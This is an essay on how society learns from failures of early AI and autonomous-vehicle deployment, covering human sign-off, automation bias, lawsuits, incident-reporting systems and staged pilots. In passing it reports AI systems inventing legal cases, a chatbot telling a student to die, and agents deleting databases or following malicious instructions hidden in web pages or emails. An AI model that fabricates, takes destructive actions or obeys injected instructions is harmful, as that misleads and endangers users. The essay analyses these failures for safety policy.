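Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND studied a single technology, driverless cars, and simulated 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

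| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than today's human drivers by 2035. Introducing them early saves more lives over the long term in all 500 futures.

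This result assumes that the cars are already a little safer than people at launch, so society takes no gamble of the kind Gans describes. It also assumes that they improve faster the more they drive. Waymo's cars became much safer than human drivers after travelling less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in one year, which supports starting early but casts some doubt on the need for mass adoption. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right moment was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, though RAND states that this didn't influence the report.

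Acemoglu and Lensman assume that waiting produces information at no risk, while Gans assumes that it produces no information. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about misuse, but leave that for later research. Which assumption is better depends on the task. The view of Gans and RAND fits driving, because crashes are visible and an operator can withdraw a fleet overnight. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits AI research better, because a fault could stay hidden and pass into later models.

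Gans assumes that full use always reveals harm in time. If harm in the example above might not surface, early adoption is worthwhile only when the probability that it does is above about 47%. At a probability of 10%, society would bear the expected loss of 0.2 and learn too little to justify continuing. Anyone who argues for automating a task early because of what it will teach should therefore show that people will notice, trace and report its failures.

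### What human sign-off does to learning

Developers can learn a lot when a person approves each result. If a doctor changes an AI's draft and the system keeps both versions, the developer gets a labelled example of an error that never reached a patient. Utah's staged review of prescription renewals produces such records.

But people often fix errors without recording them. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 referral letters, 100 of them with a serious mistake, and doctors correct 80 of those without reporting them. If the developer counts only the complaints that follow, it sees at most 20 failures and concludes that the system is wrong no more than 0.2% of the time. If the clinic then stops checking, the error rate that patients experience rises fivefold, to 1%. This may surprise the developer, because it had no record of the corrected mistakes it needed to study.

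Over-reliance on the machine also corrupts the record. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested scores, supposedly from an AI, for breast scans. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Each time a radiologist accepted a wrong suggestion, a hospital's log would have shown the doctor and the AI agreeing. A developer that treated agreement as proof of accuracy would count those errors as correct answers.

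Lawyers have also relied on AI that invents cases. Besides the New York case described earlier, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers similar incidents in Utah and California. In the California case, nobody had disclosed the use of AI or verified its output. These errors came to light partly because opposing lawyers have every reason to check a brief. No opposing side checks a radiologist's reading of a scan, so a lapse there could go unnoticed much longer.

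The person who signs can also attract blame that belongs elsewhere. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, a human operator can protect a technology and its maker by absorbing the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation. Accounts that dwell on pilot error leave out how automation had reduced the pilots' practice at flying by hand.

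An accident can reveal flaws in a company's system while the legal blame falls on an individual operator. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her, and that its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

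The investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, so this example only partly fits Elish's idea. But the criminal case explained only why the driver had failed as a backup. Other developers learned about the software and the staffing because the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigated and published its findings.

Juries may shift blame in a similar way. An AI system isn't a legal person, so a jury can't make it pay a share of the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses mock jurors to study who takes the blame that people would otherwise put on the machine. The deployer could take all of it, or some could "leak" to the user or even the victim. A professional who expects to be blamed for an AI's mistake has a reason not to report it, especially after approving the result.

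### What lawsuits do to learning

Lawsuits can uncover facts a company would rather not disclose. In the Autopilot case against Tesla, an outside researcher retrieved crash data that the company had denied having. The studies of medical devices suggest that firms learn under this pressure, since products introduced during and after mass litigation seem to have been safer.

Most lawsuits end in settlements, though, which are often confidential. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks on terms it didn't publish. Without the federal investigation, other developers might have learned very little from her death.

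Legal advice can stop a firm from learning even from its own accidents. American rules of evidence prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but many courts will still admit the company's own investigation of the accident. A cautious lawyer may therefore tell engineers not to write down their conclusions, or run the inquiry personally to keep it privileged, which leaves the engineers on the next project with no findings to read.

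The cases that reach a written decision are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with recorded incidents. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of the opinions but has almost no counterpart among the incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart in the opinions. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but someone who studied only court opinions would learn much more about copyright than about why AI systems fail.

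*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that shows a similar pattern. Deployers barely appear in the study, though their experience would be the most useful to a hospital or bank deciding whether to drop human sign-off.

Deployers may have more failures than the records show. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted over 700 American lawsuits involving generative AI from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that deployers carry most of the risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Deployers could still be missing from the records if their customers don't know that AI was involved, if they settle early, or if plaintiffs prefer to sue richer defendants. In recent deepfake cases, for instance, plaintiffs have sued AI developers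 such as xAI, according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*.

Some of the missing information is probably in insurers' files. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&amp;O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that lawyers' malpractice insurers have begun to see claims linked to AI. Lawyers are deployers, and insurers can pay a malpractice claim without a published judgment. Insurers could warn their customers about common failures, but they compete on knowing which risks to avoid, so they may not share the details.

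Lawsuits are also becoming rarer relative to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that business spending on access to leading models has grown 25-fold since 2023 while lawsuits have roughly tripled, so there are now about 12% as many lawsuits per dollar as in 2023. The systems may be safer, but it is equally possible that businesses are using them for work where victims rarely sue, or that the lawsuits haven't been filed yet, as happened with chatbots.

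### Four reporting systems

Reporting rules can produce lessons without waiting for a lawsuit. The United States has several, and they fail in different places.

| System | Who reports | Protection for the reporter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports to the road safety regulator, NHTSA | Makers and operators of automated and driver-assistance systems | The company can ask to keep some details confidential | No mileage, and some explanations are missing |
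| Device reports to the FDA | Manufacturers and hospitals must; doctors and patients may | A report is not an admission of fault | Someone must first suspect the device |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily | Anonymity and limited immunity from penalties | Can't measure how often failures happen |
| Risk disclosures to the SEC | Companies listed on American markets | None specific to AI | Covers risks to investors |

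Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, so a company can't omit a crash because the software switched off just before impact. Companies can ask the regulator to withhold the software version, whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Tesla had all three withheld for years, so other developers could see that a Tesla had crashed but not which weakness to look for in their own cars.

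The number of reports can also mislead. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data will know about more crashes than a rival that waits for customers to complain, so it may look more dangerous. Companies can also omit important facts. Cruise sent NHTSA reports on its 2023 San Francisco crash that didn't mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. It later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, which were small sums for a company owned by General Motors.

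Medical device reports depend on someone suspecting the device. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. This works fairly well when a pump stops. But when an AI misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees, the cancer may appear a year later and look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) and concluded that the reporting system wasn't good enough to assess their safety. A better form would record the software version, the AI's output, and whether the doctor saw that output before deciding.

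Aviation has dealt more directly with people's fear of reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington after the crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, since 1976. It removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days will usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

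AI has no close equivalent, although some developers now volunteer information. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) collects announcements in which AI companies described their own systems misbehaving. These announcements are valuable, but the companies choose what to reveal. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public.

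Companies can be liable for misleading statements in their public securities filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings warn people about AI harms. They used language models to sort AI incidents and the risks disclosed in filings into the same 24 types. In half of the 1,901 incidents with company filings both before and after, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of social harms, such as damage to the news media or democracy. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the kind of harm its Gemini chatbot did when it told a student to die, but not the harm to independent Turkish news sites that lost 60–80% of their search traffic after Google changed its algorithms.

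The share that companies had missed depends on how broadly the researchers define a type of risk, and it fell from 50% to 26% when they counted any disclosed AI harm as a match. Even so, only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its filing to mention the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2%. Even when a filing shows that a firm knows its chatbot might cause injury, other firms may not learn from it how to prevent that injury.

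### Which lessons carry over

Lessons from early automation apply better to riskier tasks when they concern what a system did than when they concern the setting that limited the damage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly argues, in the context of insurance, that the loss depends on both what an agent did and where it did it. For example, deleting a test database wastes an afternoon, but the same command on a hospital's live records could delay treatment.

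Developers have learned from using coding agents to limit permissions, keep backups where the agent can't reach them, record every action and require confirmation before a deletion. A hospital or bank could adopt all of these practices. Weaknesses in the underlying model also carry over to riskier tasks. If a coding agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, an agent built on the same model may follow instructions hidden in a patient's email.

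The safeguards that limit the harm from coding errors don't carry over to some riskier tasks. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks and automatic tests catch 95% of those mistakes, so programmers see a failure rate of 0.05%. In a task with no equivalent test, such as deciding whether a patient still needs a drug, the same model would have a failure rate 20 times higher. Programmers may also get into the habit of letting an agent work and fixing the results afterwards, which would be dangerous in a pharmacy.

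Supervised driving has similar limits. It gives a company recordings of unusual roads, weather and behaviour that help train a driverless system. But when a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Engineers have to simulate it, and the result depends on how they assume other road users would have reacted. Tesla's customers have supervised its driving system for billions of miles, yet its robotaxis in Austin seem to crash more often than human drivers. Waymo has a much better record with far fewer miles. The companies use different sensors, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that many supervised miles don't guarantee safe unsupervised driving.

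Supervised driving also teaches companies how to keep a bored person alert, which they don't need to know to run driverless cars. That lesson may be more useful to hospitals that ask radiologists to approve thousands of AI readings.

### Reporting duties, immunity and pilots

A duty to report helps most with the third condition, because it spreads lessons that firms have already learned. Some evidence suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a warning from cybersecurity, where companies' risk disclosures had been associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after new guidance in 2011 led firms to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure.

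An AI reporting rule should therefore require firms to report the details of specific failures, including the model version, the permissions it had, the action it took, and who noticed and how. Firms should also report how often they use the system, since ten failures in a thousand uses and ten in a billion call for different responses. The rule should cover near misses, such as the deletion that came before PocketOS's, which firms could have learned from with little harm done.

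Limited immunity would help uncover errors that only a professional knows about. A doctor who wrongly approved an AI's recommendation could report it within ten days without facing discipline, as a pilot can, while the patient kept the right to sue. Some doctors would still stay quiet for fear of being sued. US federal law has partly addressed this problem since 2005 by keeping most reports to registered patient safety organisations out of malpractice cases, although the patient's medical record remains available. Extending this protection to AI failures would do patients little harm if they could still get the system's logs.

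Staged pilots avoid much of the transfer problem because people learn from the riskier task itself. In Gans's model, society adopts a reversible technology either fully or not at all, because each additional unit of use reveals the same amount of information. But a closely monitored pilot could reveal much more for its size. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of harm, if a trial at 5% of full scale had a 90% chance of exposing the harm, it would be worth 0.54, compared with 0.43 for adopting everywhere at once, because society would risk far less to learn almost as much.

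That 90% has to come from the design of the trial. The professional should record a decision before seeing the AI's, so that any agreement between them is independent. Someone outside the company should recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree as well as those where they differ. Patients need follow-up long enough for a missed diagnosis to appear, and the regulator should decide beforehand what result would stop the trial.

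Small pilots will still miss some dangers, such as rare fatal errors. One bank's trial of a trading agent also can't show what happens when a hundred banks run similar agents that all sell at once. Regulators could test that with simulations, but the results would depend on how well they modelled the other banks.
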